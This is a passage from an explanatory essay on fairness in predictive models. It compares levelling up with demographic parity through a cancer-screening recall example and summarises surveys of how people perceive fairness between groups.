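The same approach works for precision or for the rate of positive decisions. Lowering a better-served group's recall doesn't help to meet the requirement, so the software has no reason to do it unless another group's gain depends on it. Applied to the example with 100 future cancers in each group, the options are:

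| Requirement | Recall, Black patients | Recall, white patients | Cancers detected | Extra false alarms | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of 70% | 70% | 80% | 150 | 15 | 5 |
| Equal recall | 70% | 70% | 140 | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum of 80% | 80% | 80% | 160 | 55 | 35 |

Their own worked example uses the Adult data and the rate of positive decisions. They adjusted the threshold for each sex separately, which produced many classifiers, and kept those that no other classifier beat on both accuracy and the minimum rate. As they raised the minimum, women's rate rose while men's stayed the same until the two were equal, and then both rose together. A second test, with true negative rates, gave a similar pattern.

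They then compared three ways of raising the rate for women:

| Method | Women's rate | Men's rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demographic parity | Rises partway | Falls to meet it | Middle |
| Levelling up fully | Rises to men's original rate | Unchanged | Lowest |
| Levelling up partly | Same as under ordinary parity | Unchanged | Highest |

Women's gains under ordinary parity did not require men's losses. Partial levelling up gave women the same rate as ordinary parity with fewer errors, though it left a gap between women and men. Closing that gap without lowering men's rate means accepting more errors. In the extreme case, a rule that required nearly everyone to get a positive decision would be wrong for about three-quarters of them, because more than 75% of the people in the data have a negative outcome. Mittelstadt and colleagues measured these results on the training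 data because new data would have made the curves noisier. The method also requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision.

Raising the minimum from 70% to 80% in the screening example gives 40 more Black patients a false alarm to detect ten more cancers. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe levelling up as deliberately producing more false positives for disadvantaged groups and providing the resources to follow them up. The higher minimum benefits Black patients as a group if detecting a cancer is worth more than four false alarms, and harms them if it is worth less.

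If detecting a cancer is worth ten false alarms, doctors should follow up every patient with a risk above about 9%. That includes white patients at 20%, but the minimum recall rate doesn't require doctors to follow them up once their group's recall is high enough. A common threshold would treat patients in both groups according to their risk. A minimum rate is therefore most useful as a safeguard when the hospital doesn't trust its risk estimates for one of the groups. It also needs a limit on false alarms, since a system that labels everyone as high risk has perfect recall. Mittelstadt and colleagues offer no formula for choosing the minimum and want people to set it case by case, considering the harms to each group.

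### What people prefer

Surveys give some idea of whether the public shares these views. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers for each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer. Participants saw two algorithms' predictions for ten imaginary people, along with the true outcomes, and chose which algorithm was more discriminatory. After at most 20 choices, the researchers worked out which of four balance requirements best matched each person's answers.

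Demographic parity best matched participants' judgments in both scenarios, although the researchers had expected most people to favor equal accuracy in the medical one. This is surprising for cancer, where equal rates of diagnosis are of little use to patients if the diagnoses are wrong. But the two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate overall, so participants never had to give up accuracy for equality.

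In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) came closer to the screening dispute by asking 85 people to rate cancer prediction models on a seven-point scale from most unfair to most fair. In one of the 28 questions, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, and there was three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated three models for use on both races. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

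When participants had no information about the separate models, or when those models were equally accurate, they preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed, participants tended to rate the model that kept the difference as fairer. This seems odd, because the model with 88% accuracy for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A, but participants may have doubted that it was achievable. Tong and colleagues also report that people accepted differences more readily when the differences were consistent with the amount of data, which is hard to reconcile with their report that people accepted differences less when they blamed imbalanced data collection.

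The participants came from a university's computer science mailing lists, its graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so they probably knew more about prediction than most patients. They also never rated a model with 78% accuracy for both races, the option most like the hospital's second step. Even the 83% model raised accuracy for Race B while lowering it for Race A.
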